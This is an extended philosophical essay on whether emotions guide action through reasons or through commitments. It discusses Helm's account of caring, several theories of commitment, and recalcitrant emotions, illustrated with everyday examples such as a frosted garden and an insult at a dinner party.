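What counts as a threat to a thing also depends on what someone cares about it *as*. In *Personal Love and Intimacy*, Helm gives the example of a favourite water pitcher. If he cares about it as a tool, he may be afraid that someone will bang it on the counter and damage the spout, but he won't mind a scratch. If he cares about it as a work of art, he will mind a scratch but may not mind a leak. He need not have put any of this into words, and he may discover that he cares about the pitcher as a tool only when he notices that tarnish doesn't bother him. Similarly, if Joan worries about the beans but not the dahlias,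 she probably cares about the garden as a source of food, even if she says otherwise.

### Emotions as felt evaluations

Helm calls emotions *felt evaluations*. In *Emotions as Evaluative Feelings* (2009), Helm argues that emotions are ways of being pleased or pained by circumstances that matter to us, and rejects the traditional explanation of how emotions feel in terms of bodily sensations. On this account, when Joan fears for her garden, she is pained by the threat to it, and if the frost misses it, she will feel relief by being pleased that the threat has passed. She evaluates the frost by being pained by it, so the pain is not a sensation that accompanies her evaluation. Goldie likewise denies that the feeling is an addition to a separate thought.

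For Helm, Joan's discomfort is her sense of how much the frost matters. His account therefore doesn't need Greenspan's idea that the discomfort of fear gives a person an extra reason to act. Helm describes felt evaluations as passive responses, in which a thing's import impresses itself on us, so Joan doesn't choose her discomfort.

Fear, relief and sorrow fit this description well, but surprise fits less well because people can be surprised without being pleased or pained. Helm would have to say that neutral surprise is not an emotion, or that it involves pleasure or pain too slight to notice.

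### How one emotion commits a person to others

Helm thinks that if Joan is afraid of the frost, her fear commits her to other emotions, in the circumstances that call for them, because they have the same focus. She ought to be relieved if the frost spares the garden and sad if she finds the beans black in the morning. She ought to hope for cloud, which would keep the ground warmer, and to be somewhat annoyed if her grandson has taken the garden fleece to build a den.

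He makes the same point about giving a talk. Someone who fears that his talk will go badly is inconsistent if he is pleased when it does, or even if he isn't relieved when it goes well. If an audience member interrupts him and he gets angry, his anger is connected in this way with his worry and relief about the talk, but not with his anger at a child who broke his window, because the two angers have different focuses.

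The idea of a focus also explains why some mixed feelings are consistent. Joan might be sad that the frost killed the garden and also relieved that she won't spend the summer weeding. These feelings are consistent because her sadness is focused on the garden and her relief on her back, which weeding would strain.

One could describe all this as a disposition. Jesse Prinz says roughly that someone who likes a thing is disposed to feel joy and other positive emotions when she interacts with it. Helm replies that joy would be inappropriate if he interacted with his prized Ming vase by dropping it. Prinz could easily add that the emotion depends on how things go for the vase. But Helm's main objection is that a disposition is only a fact about what someone *tends* to feel, whereas Joan *ought* to feel relief.

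Helm argues for this with a case adapted from Julia Annas. A woman is courteous to her colleagues but humiliates waiters. A colleague convinces her that she ought to respect everyone, and she sincerely says so, but she keeps humiliating waiters and doesn't feel bad about it. If her judgement only described her dispositions, she ought to withdraw it as inaccurate. Helm thinks her feelings ought to change instead. Most people would agree with him, but perhaps only because waiters deserve respect. In his own reversed version, a woman who respects everyone is talked into caring only about politeness to her equals, and there he thinks it more plausible that her feelings are right and her new judgement is wrong. So the case shows that a mismatch between feelings and judgement calls for some adjustment, but not what makes one adjustment better than the other.

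### Missing one feeling and missing them all

Helm calls the pattern of feelings *projectible*, meaning roughly that it extends to new situations. If Joan has worried about frost and drought, we can expect her to worry about slugs. The pattern is also rational, in the sense that she ought to have the feelings that belong to it. Helm concludes that for the garden to matter to Joan, or have import for her, *just is* for it to be the focus of such a pattern of emotions and desires. In creatures that can make evaluative judgements, those judgements are also part of the pattern.

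Suppose the frost misses the garden and Joan, for no particular reason, feels nothing. Helm would count this as a small failure of rationality, but if such failures are isolated, they don't show that she has stopped caring. If she felt nothing because her sister was in hospital, it need not be a failure, since Helm says only that she ought to be relieved *other things being equal*.

Her neighbour Keith likes to say he is devoted to his garden. But frost doesn't worry him, he doesn't notice droughts, and he wasn't sad when his pear tree blew down, just as he was never pleased when it fruited. Keith doesn't care about his garden, so when he feels nothing after a frost, he isn't breaking any commitment that earlier feelings gave him.

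If Keith sincerely and consistently *judges* that his garden matters, his case is less clear. Helm says that such a judgement also commits a person to having the corresponding emotions. When someone's judgements and feelings do not generally agree, Helm thinks there may be no clear fact about what matters to that person.

### Why caring already involves motivation

Joan's fear commits her to wanting to protect the plants and, other things being equal, to acting on that desire. She might cover the beans with fleece, bring the pots indoors, or plant later next year. Helm says that if fear never or rarely moved someone to act, we would have to ask whether she could feel fear at all. Desires also commit people to emotions. If Joan wants the dahlias to flower in August, she ought to be disappointed if they don't.

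Followers of Hume often treat a desire as simply a state that leads someone to pursue a goal. Helm objects that a chess computer has goals in this sense and pursues them in an instrumentally rational way, but doesn't care whether it wins. According to Vierkant's review of Helm's *Emotional Reason*, Helm contrasts the computer with a dog that wants to leave the house because it values the fresh air. Helm considers the dog, but not the computer, an agent because things have import for the dog.

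This changes the problem that led Döring to emotions, which was how an evaluation could move anyone to act. Helm thinks the evaluation was never separate from the motivation. To fear the frost is to find it a danger *worth avoiding*, and Joan could not generally find things worth avoiding without being moved to avoid them. He thinks calm judgements can also move people directly, provided they really commit the person to something's import. That would explain how the woman who heard about the toddler's punishment from a friend could be moved to complain without feeling indignant. Helm calls this capacity the will and accepts that it can fail through weakness or listlessness.

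He also thinks that some emotional actions have a point without being a means to anything. Someone who jumps for joy is celebrating, and someone who cries out of sadness is mourning. Joy presents its target as a good worth celebrating, and sorrow presents its target as a loss worth mourning. It is therefore plausible that Helen's loss gives her reason to mourn, although a tracking theorist could accept this and say that her grief tracks that reason. Some of what grieving people do, such as leaving the post unopened, is also hard to describe as mourning. Helm sets aside behaviour such as trembling, which fear may simply cause.

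Helm's theory also suggests an answer to the puzzle about Daniel, because it allows feelings to contribute to his backing away even when he is calm. He cares about his safety, and part of caring about it is that he would be afraid if the dog got hold of his sleeve and relieved when it let go. If he had no such feelings or desires in any situation, the bared teeth would matter to him about as much as an opponent's queen matters to a chess computer. So the capacity for feelings helps to guide action even when the feelings are absent, because without it nothing would matter enough to act on.

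However, that is a role for the *capacity* to feel, which Ruth and Daniel both have. Ruth's fear on the day adds only one more commitment to the importance of her safety. Daniel already has the same commitment through his other feelings and his judgement, so it is not obvious that Ruth is better placed to guide her actions than he is to guide his.

### Whether the account is circular

Joan's fear is warranted only if the garden matters to her, but the garden matters to her only because she has feelings such as this fear. Helm raises this circularity as an objection himself and asks which comes first, import or the emotions. He answers that neither does, and that they form a "holistic package", no part of which is intelligible without the rest.

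Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. If Joan's belief that the beans are alive doesn't match the world, she should change the belief, but if her desire that they live doesn't match the world, she should change the world. On Helm's view, emotions seem to need both directions at once, since they respond to import and also help to create it. He draws the unusual conclusion that direction of fit doesn't apply to import.

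As Lacewing explains in *Emotion and Cognition*, Helm holds that only the broad pattern of a person's feelings and judgements constitutes import, so a single emotion can be mistaken about it. A phobia, for example, is out of line with how the person otherwise evaluates the thing she fears. Similarly, English speakers give the word "frost" its meaning by how they use it, but one speaker can still use it wrongly. The circle would be vicious if each emotion made its own focus important, because then no emotion could be wrong about what matters. Since Helm's view allows for such mistakes, he is right that a circle of this kind can be harmless.

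It is harder to see how caring begins. Suppose Joan has just inherited the garden and worries about a forecast for the first time. Helm says an emotion with no pattern to sustain it involves a false commitment. But he counts the feelings a person *would* have in other circumstances as part of the pattern, so it may be in place before Joan has felt much. If she would be relieved or sad tomorrow, depending on the weather, the garden may already matter to her.

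But this tells us what Joan would feel, and Helm needs to explain why she *ought* to feel it. He says a past pattern of emotions commits people to later ones, but at the first twinge there is no past pattern. He could reply that caring develops gradually and the commitment strengthens as the pattern builds up. That seems reasonable, but it implies the first emotion commits Joan to very little. The claim that to feel *an* emotion is to be committed to something's importance would then be true mainly of people who already care.

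### Animals and infants

Helm says that dogs and cats have the patterns of emotion that make up caring, although they have no language and cannot make evaluative judgements. His commitments are therefore unlike promises, which a person undertakes. *Five Theses About Caring* also defends the view that animals can care, but denies that caring is an emotion or reducible to belief or desire.

A dog that whines when its owner leaves and bounds about when she returns does seem to care about her. But it is odd to say that the dog *ought* to be glad. If it stayed in its basket when she returned, we would be more likely to wonder whether it was ill than to think it had failed rationally.

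Helm has two ways to make this less odd. He says that the understanding involved in caring can be practical, like the understanding of numbers people show when they give correct change. However, someone who gives the wrong change can usually see the mistake when a customer points it out, and a dog cannot similarly see a mistake in its feelings. Helm also accepts Donald Davidson's idea that we understand minds in terms of rationality. To treat the dog as caring about its owner, we have to expect its feelings to cohere. The "ought" would then be a standard we use to make sense of the dog, which the dog itself would not have to be able to apply.

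This second answer is plausible, but it makes commitment much less demanding than the word suggests. Joan can notice that she felt nothing when the frost missed the garden, wonder whether she still cares about it, and decide what to do, whereas a dog can't do any of this. Helm does recognise a difference, since he thinks language and judgement transform human emotions. But if commitment is to explain how people *guide* their actions, the ability to notice and correct their own responses probably matters more than the pattern they share with dogs.

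Infants raise a further problem, because Helm thinks nobody can have the capacity for only one type of emotion. He says that fear is unintelligible apart from emotions such as relief, disappointment, joy, anger and hope. A one-year-old who screams when her mother leaves and beams when she returns has several of these. A newborn who startles at a bang has fewer, and probably doesn't hope for anything. Helm could say that the newborn is not yet afraid, or that fear itself comes in degrees. The second answer fits better with how children develop, but it weakens the claim that the whole set of emotions must be in place before any one of them makes sense.

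### Whether the rational requirement is too strong

Joan's relief would be appropriate if the frost missed, but the claim that her earlier fear makes it *irrational* not to feel relief is stronger. Her circumstances might explain the connection between the two emotions just as well. The threat of frost gave her a reason to be afraid, and its passing gives her a reason to be relieved. A person who responds well to reasons will normally feel both emotions, without any extra rule linking them.

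Helm would object that the frost gives Joan's lodger no comparable reason, because the garden doesn't matter to him, and that the pattern makes it matter to Joan. A critic could answer that a flourishing garden gives everyone *some* reason to be pleased, and that people differ in which of these reasons they attend to. Which explanation is right depends on whether things can be worth caring about before anyone cares about them.

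The requirement also has trouble with people who lose interest. Suppose Joan gradually stops caring about the garden over five years. This isn't irrational. But if each past worry commits her to later feelings, then each later feeling she fails to have looks like a small failure, and she could lose interest only by being irrational repeatedly. Helm could say that her commitment is either to respond to the garden or to give up the idea that it matters. He does say that people must attend to what has import, or else they undermine the idea that it has import for them. On that reading, Joan does nothing wrong by losing interest, but her feelings bind her less tightly than "commitment" suggests, since she can always escape by ceasing to care.

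Depression is a problem for the other half of the account, on which a general absence of feeling means a person doesn't care. A depressed gardener may feel nothing about her garden for six months and be distressed that she can't, which would be strange if the garden no longer mattered to her. Helm can point to that distress, and to her judgement that the garden matters, as what remains of the pattern. If those went too, he would have to say that she had stopped caring, whereas some people who have recovered from depression would say that their illness was hiding their concern.

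*Emotionally guiding our actions* makes caring central, but Carman declines in a note to adopt Helm's requirement. This is sensible if the aim is only to explain how the hiker sees the danger as a reason, since it is enough for that that people who care about things usually show it in what they feel, notice and do. But without the requirement, the pattern is just a regularity in Joan's feelings, and her fear no longer *commits* her to anything.

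### What emotions answer to

Helm's theory allows emotions to track something. If Joan covers her beans in a panic on a mild night when no one has forecast frost, her fear is mistaken, however much she loves the garden. Whether an emotion is mistaken depends on facts about its target, and people can be good or bad at detecting frost, just as the mountaineer can be at detecting unstable snow. Helm even says that people act because they appreciate import as a reason for acting. He disagrees with tracking theorists about the importance of the garden, which he thinks Joan's feelings help to create rather than simply detect.

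Individual emotions can also be judged against this importance, because the rest of the pattern can show them to be out of place. It is less clear what the pattern as a whole can be judged against. Suppose a miser worries about his money, rejoices when it grows and resents every bill. His feelings fit together at least as well as Joan's do. Vierkant objects that Helm's theory is left with coherence as its only standard of correctness, though Helm had criticised other philosophers for relying on it. He adds that when people in Helm's examples have conflicting feelings and judgements, they always resolve the conflict in the way readers find plausible, although nothing in the theory guarantees this. Helm does distinguish whether something matters to a person from whether it *ought* to, and he devotes part of the book to how people deliberate about the second question, but Vierkant had read that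 part and was not persuaded.

Lacewing makes a related objection. Helm follows John McDowell in holding that values depend on our responses in general but not on any particular response. Lacewing points out that import would then still depend on Joan, even though it wouldn't depend on her mood on a given day. He thinks Helm overlooks how much people learn from others about what deserves fear, pride or grief.

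In his later work, Helm extends the pattern across people. He thinks that if you resent something I did, I ought to feel guilty and other people ought to be indignant, and that such connected feelings make up a community's shared values. This provides a standard outside each person for judging her feelings, but a community's feelings can also fit together around something bad. In Huckleberry Finn's hometown, people's indignation at those who helped slaves escape supported Huck's guilt about helping Jim. Helm replies that people can experience their own social roles in ways that clash with the community's understanding of those roles, and that this gives them grounds to contest that understanding.

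## Commitments instead of reasons as the link between emotion and action

On Helm's theory, to feel an emotion is to be committed to something's importance, and even a dog can have commitments of this kind. People usually use the word for something more demanding, such as commitment to a husband or a career, or to a conclusion that follows from one's premises. Whether commitments can explain how emotions help people act depends on which of these kinds of commitment an emotion could involve.

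Suppose Nora and Beth are at a birthday dinner when another guest, Graham, says that their friend Leo, who is not there, got his job only because people felt sorry for him after his stroke. Both women care about Leo and think the remark is unfair. Nora is angry, but Beth is not, because she has known Graham for years and expects nothing better from him.

Nora and Beth have the same reasons for action. The unfairness of the remark is a reason to object to it, and their friendship with Leo gives them a further reason that the other guests lack. They also have reasons not to object, since a row would spoil the host's evening and Leo hates people making a fuss about him. If Nora's anger adds anything to these reasons, it might add a commitment.

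### Commitments people make by an act of will

In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang discusses the commitments people make to lovers, friends and projects. In her example, you are dating Harry, who is in hospital with a full bedpan. Before you commit to him, the bedpan seems like the nurses' problem. Afterwards, you may see its being full as a reason to empty it yourself. Chang thinks your commitment made it a reason. On her view, you commit to Harry by *willing* his interests to be reasons for you, much as someone might stipulate what a new word will mean. You can do this without Harry knowing, whereas a promise needs another person to accept it.

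Chang denies that an emotion could be such a commitment. A commitment must be something a person can decide to make, even if she sometimes makes it without deciding, and nobody can become affectionate just by deciding to. Commitments can also outlast the feelings that usually go with them. For example, an unhappy wife may be committed to a husband she has no desire to be with. Chang also rejects Helm's account, because people cannot decide to have the felt evaluations it describes.

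So Nora's anger is not a commitment in Chang's sense, though it may result from one. If Nora committed herself to Leo years ago, that may be why she sees an insult to him as her concern. But commitments wouldn't replace reasons here, because Chang introduces them to explain where some of our reasons come from. Nora would have created her special reason to defend Leo by committing herself to him, and her anger could then track that reason like any other.

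Creating reasons in this way may seem too easy, but Schaab (2019) explains in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint* that Chang limits the power to cases in which a person's other reasons have "run out". For example, if Jane's reasons don't settle whether she should pursue a career in banking or in painting, she can put her will behind one of them. Similarly, Nora's reasons may not settle whether to answer Graham at the table or take him aside later. Chang has also argued, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, that we cannot adequately explain the power to create reasons by appeal to social practices, principles, interests or values. If that is right, the power is harder to explain away, but it is also rather mysterious.

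Schaab raises the objection that a person must be able to fail to keep a commitment. If Nora's reason depends on her will, she can apparently escape it by no longer willing it. This doesn't quite show that failure is impossible, since she might go on willing it and keep quiet out of cowardice. But a commitment that she can cancel at any time without fault is weak. Schaab proposes that people who commit themselves hold themselves accountable, and so have a pro tanto obligation to themselves. Guilt fits this proposal better than anger does. If Nora woke up ashamed of having said nothing, she would be holding herself to account without having decided to.

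### Commitments people incur by having an attitude

People incur other commitments without any act of will. In his dissertation, *Enkrasia, Rationality, and Commitment* (2011), Sam Shpall observes that having some attitudes can commit us to having others. A smoker who believes she ought to quit is committed to intending to quit. Schaab, drawing on Shpall's later articles, calls this *rational commitment* and gives another example, in which people who accept two premises are committed to the conclusion that follows from them.

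In *Wide and narrow scope* (2011), Shpall argues that we need this idea to understand what is wrong with akrasia. He thinks the usual notions of reason and requirement are not enough, because wide-scope requirements have a "symmetry problem". The man who talks himself out of his resolution over a whisky is an example. A wide-scope rule against akrasia permits him either to stop drinking or to give up the judgement that he should. Yet his judgement seems to commit him to stopping, and certainly not to changing his mind.

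Bilgrami (2010), in *Précis of Self-Knowledge and Resentment*, goes further and says that beliefs and desires can themselves be commitments. He points out that "a desire to smoke" can describe either an urge, which is a disposition, or a person's view that she ought to smoke. If she never acted on the urge even in suitable conditions, we would doubt that she had it. But she can often fail to live up to a commitment and still have it, provided she tries to do better. Similarly, someone who believes that there is a table in front of her is committed to believing that she will get hurt if she runs into it, even if she has never thought about it.

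Bilgrami discusses only beliefs and desires, but *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal* applies a similar view to emotion. If someone fears that a drought will ruin a communal garden, her fear expresses her commitment to seeing the drought as a danger to the garden. By the same reasoning, Nora's anger expresses her commitment to seeing the remark as an insult.

One difficulty is that people can be angry without knowing it, whereas Bilgrami thinks they must know their own commitments, because nobody can try to live up to a commitment she is unaware of. In Goldie's example, you write a lukewarm reference for a colleague you sincerely think you have forgiven. On Bilgrami's view, your leftover anger would be only a disposition, which seems right because it affected the reference without your guiding it. But then an emotion could be a commitment only when the person is aware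 of it, which excludes some emotions that influence what people do.

### Caring about Leo

When people say that Nora is committed to Leo, they may just mean that she cares about him and has for a long time. Harry Frankfurt, who wrote influentially about caring in the 1980s, held that a person who cares about something makes herself vulnerable to losses and open to benefits depending on how it fares. Unlike a desire, which can be momentary, caring has to persist. Some people also care in such a way that they cannot bring themselves to act otherwise. Nora, for example, might find that she can't sit there while Graham laughs at Leo.

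Cheshire Calhoun describes commitment as more deliberate. In her account, a committed person plans to stay with something and is ready to protect that plan from later temptations to revise it. Many people value this steadfastness highly, but as Chang notes, Calhoun has argued that people can live well without it.

Nora's anger is too brief to be a commitment in either sense. It could show that she cares about Leo, and repeated anger on his behalf would be part of caring about him. It could also threaten a plan. If she had resolved to get on with Graham for the sake of their work together, she would have to protect that resolution from her anger.

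### Anger as a credible threat

The economist Robert Frank used "commitment" in another sense in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He imagined a man with a $200 briefcase who would lose $300 in earnings if he spent a day in court to get it back. A thief who knows that the man cares only about money can steal the briefcase safely. But if the thief knows that the man would be furious and go to court anyway, he will leave it alone. The man's temper commits him to a threat that he would lose money by carrying out. Guilt and love can make promises credible in a similar way. These commitments work only if other people can recognise the emotion, and Frank thought they often can, because blushes and facial expressions are hard to fake.

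Emotions fit this sense of commitment very well. If Graham had known that Nora had a temper, he might have kept his opinion of Leo to himself. Frank's theory helps to explain why people have emotions that sometimes do them more harm than good. But it doesn't imply that Nora *ought* to do anything now that the threat has failed to deter Graham. A bully's temper makes his threats credible too, but that doesn't justify carrying them out.

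| Sense of commitment | How a person incurs it | How it ends | What failure to keep it shows | Whether an emotion fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An act of will (Chang) | By willing that something be a reason | She stops willing it | She has neglected a reason she created | No, because nobody can decide to feel an emotion |
| A rational commitment (Shpall) | By having another attitude | She gives up that attitude | Incoherence, as in akrasia | An emotion could bring one with it |
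| An attitude as a commitment (Bilgrami) | By taking the attitude | She abandons it | She needs to try to do better | Yes, if she knows she has the emotion |
| Caring (Frankfurt) | Often gradually and without a decision | The concern fades | One lapse shows little, but many suggest that she doesn't care | An emotion can be part of caring |
| A protected plan (Calhoun) | By adopting the plan and preparing to stick to it | She completes or revises it | Lack of resolve | No, though emotions can support or threaten one |
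| A credible threat or promise (Frank) | By having a temperament that others recognise | Others stop believing in it | They misjudged her temperament | Yes |

### Carman's proposal

Carman argues against the tracking view, so she needs another account of how emotions help people act. In *Intentional Feelings, Practical Agency, and Normative Commitments*, she tentatively suggests that "the normative category of commitments" could provide one. She thinks this approach could accommodate the fact that emotional feelings are directed at the world while avoiding the tracking view's problems.

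The paper's abstract does not specify a sense of "commitment", but these aims make some senses more suitable than others. Frank's commitments are not normative, since they concern what people will do, not what they should do. Chang's are normative, but they require an act of will and work by creating reasons. Carman is also unlikely to mean caring, because she had already used it in *Emotionally guiding our actions* to explain how people treat considerations *as reasons*. If she meant only caring, the new proposal would not be much of an alternative.

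The most promising version is that an emotion brings rational commitments with it, as a belief does. This would explain why it matters that the feeling is directed. If Nora's feeling is itself anger at Graham for what he said about Leo, it can commit her to treating Graham in some ways and not others, whereas a hot face cannot commit her to anything about him. Helm's theory has this structure, since he thinks one emotion commits a person to others with the same focus. But someone could accept the general idea without his claim that such patterns of emotions make things matter.

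But a calm judgement is also directed at the world and brings commitments. Carman's proposal gives the feeling a role of its own only if Nora's anger commits her to something that Beth's judgement does not.

### What Nora's anger commits her to

Both women judge that the remark was unfair, so each would be inconsistent if she defended it later that evening. But Beth's judgement doesn't commit her to taking the matter up with Graham, so she can let it drop without inconsistency.

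Nora can turn to her pudding too, but as long as she is angry, she regards the matter as unfinished. If Graham apologises sincerely, she ought to soften. If he repeats the remark to Leo's face, she ought to become angrier. If she finds herself laughing at Graham's next joke about Leo, her laughter conflicts with her anger, and she has to give up one of them. She is not committed to speaking up at the table, but something would be wrong if she stayed angry for weeks while thinking that Graham had nothing to answer for and that no apology or explanation could make any difference to her.

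Some changes to the story separate these commitments from Nora's reasons.

- **Nora's anger cools on the way home.** The remark was just as unfair as before, so her reasons to object remain. The commitments that came with her anger are gone, and she is now in Beth's position.
- **Nora learns that Graham was quoting someone else in order to disagree with him.** She no longer has an insult to object to. If she is still angry, her anger commits her to treating Graham as an offender, so she ought to let go of it.
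- **The host begs everyone to keep the peace.** The host's plea may outweigh Nora's reasons to object, in which case she is right to say nothing. But she is still angry, and she may ring Graham the next day.

Reasons can also explain the phone call, since the unfairness of the remark still counts in favour of objecting tomorrow, when there will be no party to spoil. But Beth will have the same reason tomorrow, and nobody would find it odd if she let the matter drop, whereas it would be odd for Nora to let it drop and stay angry. This difference comes from Nora's anger, and it affects how she guides her actions, because she can notice that her behaviour doesn't fit her anger and do something about it.

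It is a modest addition, and it may not always help. Beth is free to decide each time whether Graham is worth the trouble, which might be a better way to deal with someone like him. The example also doesn't prove that the *feeling* commits Nora. A supporter of the add-on view would say that she has a judgement, a hot face and a desire for Graham to answer for what he said, and that the desire accounts for all the commitments I have described. Helm would reply that being pained by the insult already includes wanting something done about it, in which case the feeling and the desire are not separate, and we cannot attribute the commitments to just one of them. If the add-on view is right, anger can still commit people to things, but Carman's appeal to directed feelings doesn't help explain how.

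### Emotions as expressions of what people stand for

In the example so far, Nora's anger *creates* commitments. Pál-Wallin instead holds that people *express* through their emotions cares and commitments they already have, which make up a person's "evaluative orientation" and her identity as an agent. On this view, Nora was committed to Leo before the dinner, and her anger is a way of standing by him.

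Pál-Wallin argues that we need not suppose that emotions represent value. People can already represent something as offensive by believing, imagining or perceiving that it is, and an emotion can be their response. Following Schroeter, Schroeter and Jones, he demands that anyone who also attributes evaluative content to emotions show that this content helps to explain something. The demand is fair, though perceptual theorists would say they have met it with cases such as the deferential wife, who had no prior belief that her husband had wronged her.

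Pál-Wallin argues that if emotions are expressions of this kind, whether an emotion fits its object depends partly on facts about the person who has it. This works well for sentimental value. A man may be right to grieve over a lost scarf that his mother knitted, but the same grief would be out of place in a stranger who had found it on a bench. It also explains why Nora's anger seems more fitting than equal anger from a waiter who has never heard of Leo.

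The view is less attractive for insults in general. Pál-Wallin has some sympathy for the theory that a thing's value consists in certain responses to it being fitting. On this theory, a remark is offensive because anger at it is fitting. If whether anger is fitting also depends on each person's commitments, Graham's remark might be offensive for Nora but not for a guest who despises Leo. Yet Graham wronged Leo whoever was listening. Pál-Wallin can reply that fittingness depends only *partly* on the person, and that the object also has to merit the response. He would then need to say how far fittingness depends on the object.

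One could also hold that emotions depend on commitments and still reveal value. *Anger and Indignation* describes emotions as directed feelings that grasp the value of their objects, but adds that this grasp depends on the person's interests, concerns and commitments. On that account, Nora's loyalty to Leo would help her notice how nasty the remark was.

The main difficulty with Pál-Wallin's view on the question about action is that Beth is committed to Leo too. If anger only expresses a commitment, the commitment could guide both women equally well. Expressing it can still make a difference, because Nora's anger may show the rest of the table where she stands and show Nora that she is more loyal to Leo than she had realised.

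### Whether an unchosen feeling can commit anyone

Promises bind people partly because they choose to make them. People do not choose their emotions, so it may seem unfair to say that Nora has committed herself to anything by getting angry.

The objection succeeds against the idea that an emotion is a commitment in Chang's sense, but not against rational commitments, because beliefs create rational commitments even though people do not choose them. In one of Chang's own examples, an evil demon offers you a million dollars to believe that two and two make five, but you cannot believe it just by deciding to. Yet someone who believes that the last train leaves at eleven is committed to thinking that she will miss it if she arrives at midnight, and the fact that she did not choose the belief would not excuse her for denying this.

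Nora's position is similar. Her anger doesn't bind her to pursue Graham whatever happens, because she can also meet her commitment by ceasing to be angry, perhaps after deciding that he is not worth it. That makes the commitment much weaker than a promise, which she could not escape just by changing her mind. It is also easier to accept that she could acquire such a commitment without choosing to.

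### Cruel emotions

Suppose Graham insulted Leo out of malice. He enjoys seeing Leo humiliated and would be disappointed if Leo did well. His feelings fit together, so if emotions bring commitments with them, his malice seems to commit him to further insults. But it would be absurd to conclude that this commitment even partly justifies them.

Chang accepts that people can commit themselves to terrible things, including "a project of serial murder". As Schaab explains, Chang holds that the reasons people create in this way can never reverse the conclusion supported by the reasons they already had, so they cannot make a wrong action right. But they might still tip the balance between two permissible options. Schaab imagines that Jane chooses a job in banking after willing the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants to be a reason for taking it. The job is permissible, but this is a nasty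 thing to count in its favour. Schaab's solution is that an attempt to commit oneself creates a commitment only if it meets moral conditions.

That solution would be hard to extend to emotions, because malice doesn't stop being malice when it violates a moral condition. A better reply starts from a case that Liberman and Schroeder (2015), in *Commitment*, take from John Brunero. Annie believes that she has conclusive reason to attend a lecture, but she also believes that she lacks sufficient evidence for this. The first belief seems to require her to intend to go, while the second seems to require her to give up the first. She could comply with both by intending to go and abandoning her only ground for going, but that would be silly. Liberman and Schroeder conclude that we cannot weigh commitments simply by adding up all the ones that don't directly conflict.

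The same is true of Graham. His malice commits him to insulting Leo again, but he has excellent reasons to stop being malicious. Once he sees that he ought to give up the malice, the commitment that depends on it no longer counts in favour of anything, so he should not give up the malice and still deliver the insult. A cruel emotion can therefore make acting cruelly *coherent* without making it any more justified.

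This reply creates a problem for the idea that commitments could replace reasons, because it relies on asking whether Graham should have the emotion in the first place. To answer that, we have to look at whether Leo has done anything to deserve such treatment, not just whether Graham's feelings fit together. Nora's anger must pass the same test, and it does because Graham's remark was unfair.

### Whether commitments are just reasons

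Liberman and Schroeder argue that commitments are a special case of obligations, which would answer a critic who says that talk of commitments adds nothing because being committed to do something is just having a certain kind of reason to do it. They argue that obligations differ from reasons in three ways. First, obligations are strict. If you promised to go to two parties on the same night, you can be criticised for missing one even if you chose the right one, but nobody can criticise you for eating at the better of two good restaurants. Second, if you have a reason to eat somewhere, you can ask what it is, and the answer might be the salads. It makes little sense to ask what your obligation to go to a party is, because the only answer is that it is an obligation to go. Third, you can have an obligation *to* a person but not a reason to a person.

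Not all of these differences apply to Nora. Her anger seems strict in the relevant sense, because she is open to criticism if she stays angry and treats the matter as closed. But she doesn't owe it to anyone to act on her anger. If she calms down and lets the remark go, she may have failed Leo as a friend, but that would be just as true if she had never been angry. Liberman and Schroeder also allow that someone might analyse obligations in terms of reasons, so they have not ruled out a more sophisticated version of the criticism.

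Chang's discussion of intentions offers a stronger argument for distinguishing commitments from reasons. Suppose you intend to cut off your thumb at noon. In one sense it would be rational to follow through, since otherwise your action would not match your intention. But your intention gives you no *reason* to cut off your thumb. If emotions commit people in the same way, Nora's anger can commit her without giving her any new reason to confront Graham.

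That preserves the distinction but leaves Carman with a hard choice. If an emotion's commitments supply reasons, they are not an alternative to reasons. If they supply only pressure towards coherence, they cannot show that acting on the emotion is a good idea, any more than intending to cut off your thumb shows that you should. The second option is probably better for her, because her question is about practical agency, and people need to keep their feelings and actions coherent over time to guide what they do. Nora's anger can help her do that between the dinner and the phone call, but whether she should make the call still depends on what Graham said and how the call would affect Leo.

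## Emotions that persist against a person's own judgement

Clare is afraid of flying, even though she believes the plane is safe and knows that the drive to the airport is more dangerous. She is frightened from the moment the doors close. Philosophers call her fear *recalcitrant*, meaning that she has it despite her own conflicting judgement.

Nora was angry about Graham's remark at the birthday dinner and also judged it unfair, which made it hard to say what the anger added. Clare is afraid on every flight although she thinks she is safe, so her case makes the theories easier to tell apart. If fear helps people by detecting danger, Clare's fear has misfired and she can ignore it. If fear commits people to treating something as dangerous, she has that commitment whenever she flies, despite her judgement.

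### Why the fear is not a judgement

In *The significance of recalcitrant emotion* (2003), an essay in Hatzimoysis's collection, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson use such cases to argue against theories on which every emotion includes a judgement. If fear includes the judgement that its object is dangerous, then someone who doesn't judge flying dangerous can't be afraid of it, but Clare is.

A judgement theorist could answer that Clare makes both judgements and contradicts herself. D'Arms and Jacobson think the rest of her behaviour counts against this. People who are afraid of flying don't worry when their friends fly, and don't buy insurance when they have to fly themselves. They tend to say "I can't help being afraid" and don't try to defend the fear with evidence. If our only reason for attributing the second judgement to Clare is that she is afraid, the claim that fear involves a judgement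 becomes true by definition.

Another answer is that some nervous passengers are really afraid of having a panic attack. They have good reason to expect one, so their fear doesn't conflict with their beliefs. D'Arms and Jacobson accept that this may be true of some people. But it doesn't apply to someone who feels guilty about an accident she knows was not her fault.

Greenspan and Robert Roberts weaken the theory instead. In Roberts's version, Clare *construes* the flight as dangerous without believing that it is. D'Arms and Jacobson reply that construing something as dangerous must involve more than being afraid of it, or the claim is empty. Their example is a football fan who is proud of his team's victory. Pride supposedly involves the thought that something splendid is one's own, but the fan knows that he didn't win the match. If we say that he construes the victory as his, we seem to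 mean only that he is proud of it.

They also ask why Clare's construal keeps coming back, since thoughts that people have rejected don't usually keep challenging their settled opinions. They explain this by proposing that people have two systems of evaluation. Emotions such as fear, anger and disgust come from specialised mechanisms that evolved to deal with recurring problems and don't require concepts. People also evaluate things in language, and the two evaluations can conflict. This fits the fact that common phobias concern snakes, insects and heights, which threatened our ancestors.

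D'Arms and Jacobson think their explanation also accounts for which emotions persist. They invent the term "tenure rage" for anger at being refused a permanent academic post. Nobody feels tenure rage after learning that she got the post, because that kind of anger includes the belief that she was refused. But a lecturer who was refused might stay angry with the committee after concluding that its decision was fair. D'Arms and Jacobson doubt that she would still *resent* the decision, since resentment includes the thought that someone has wronged her.

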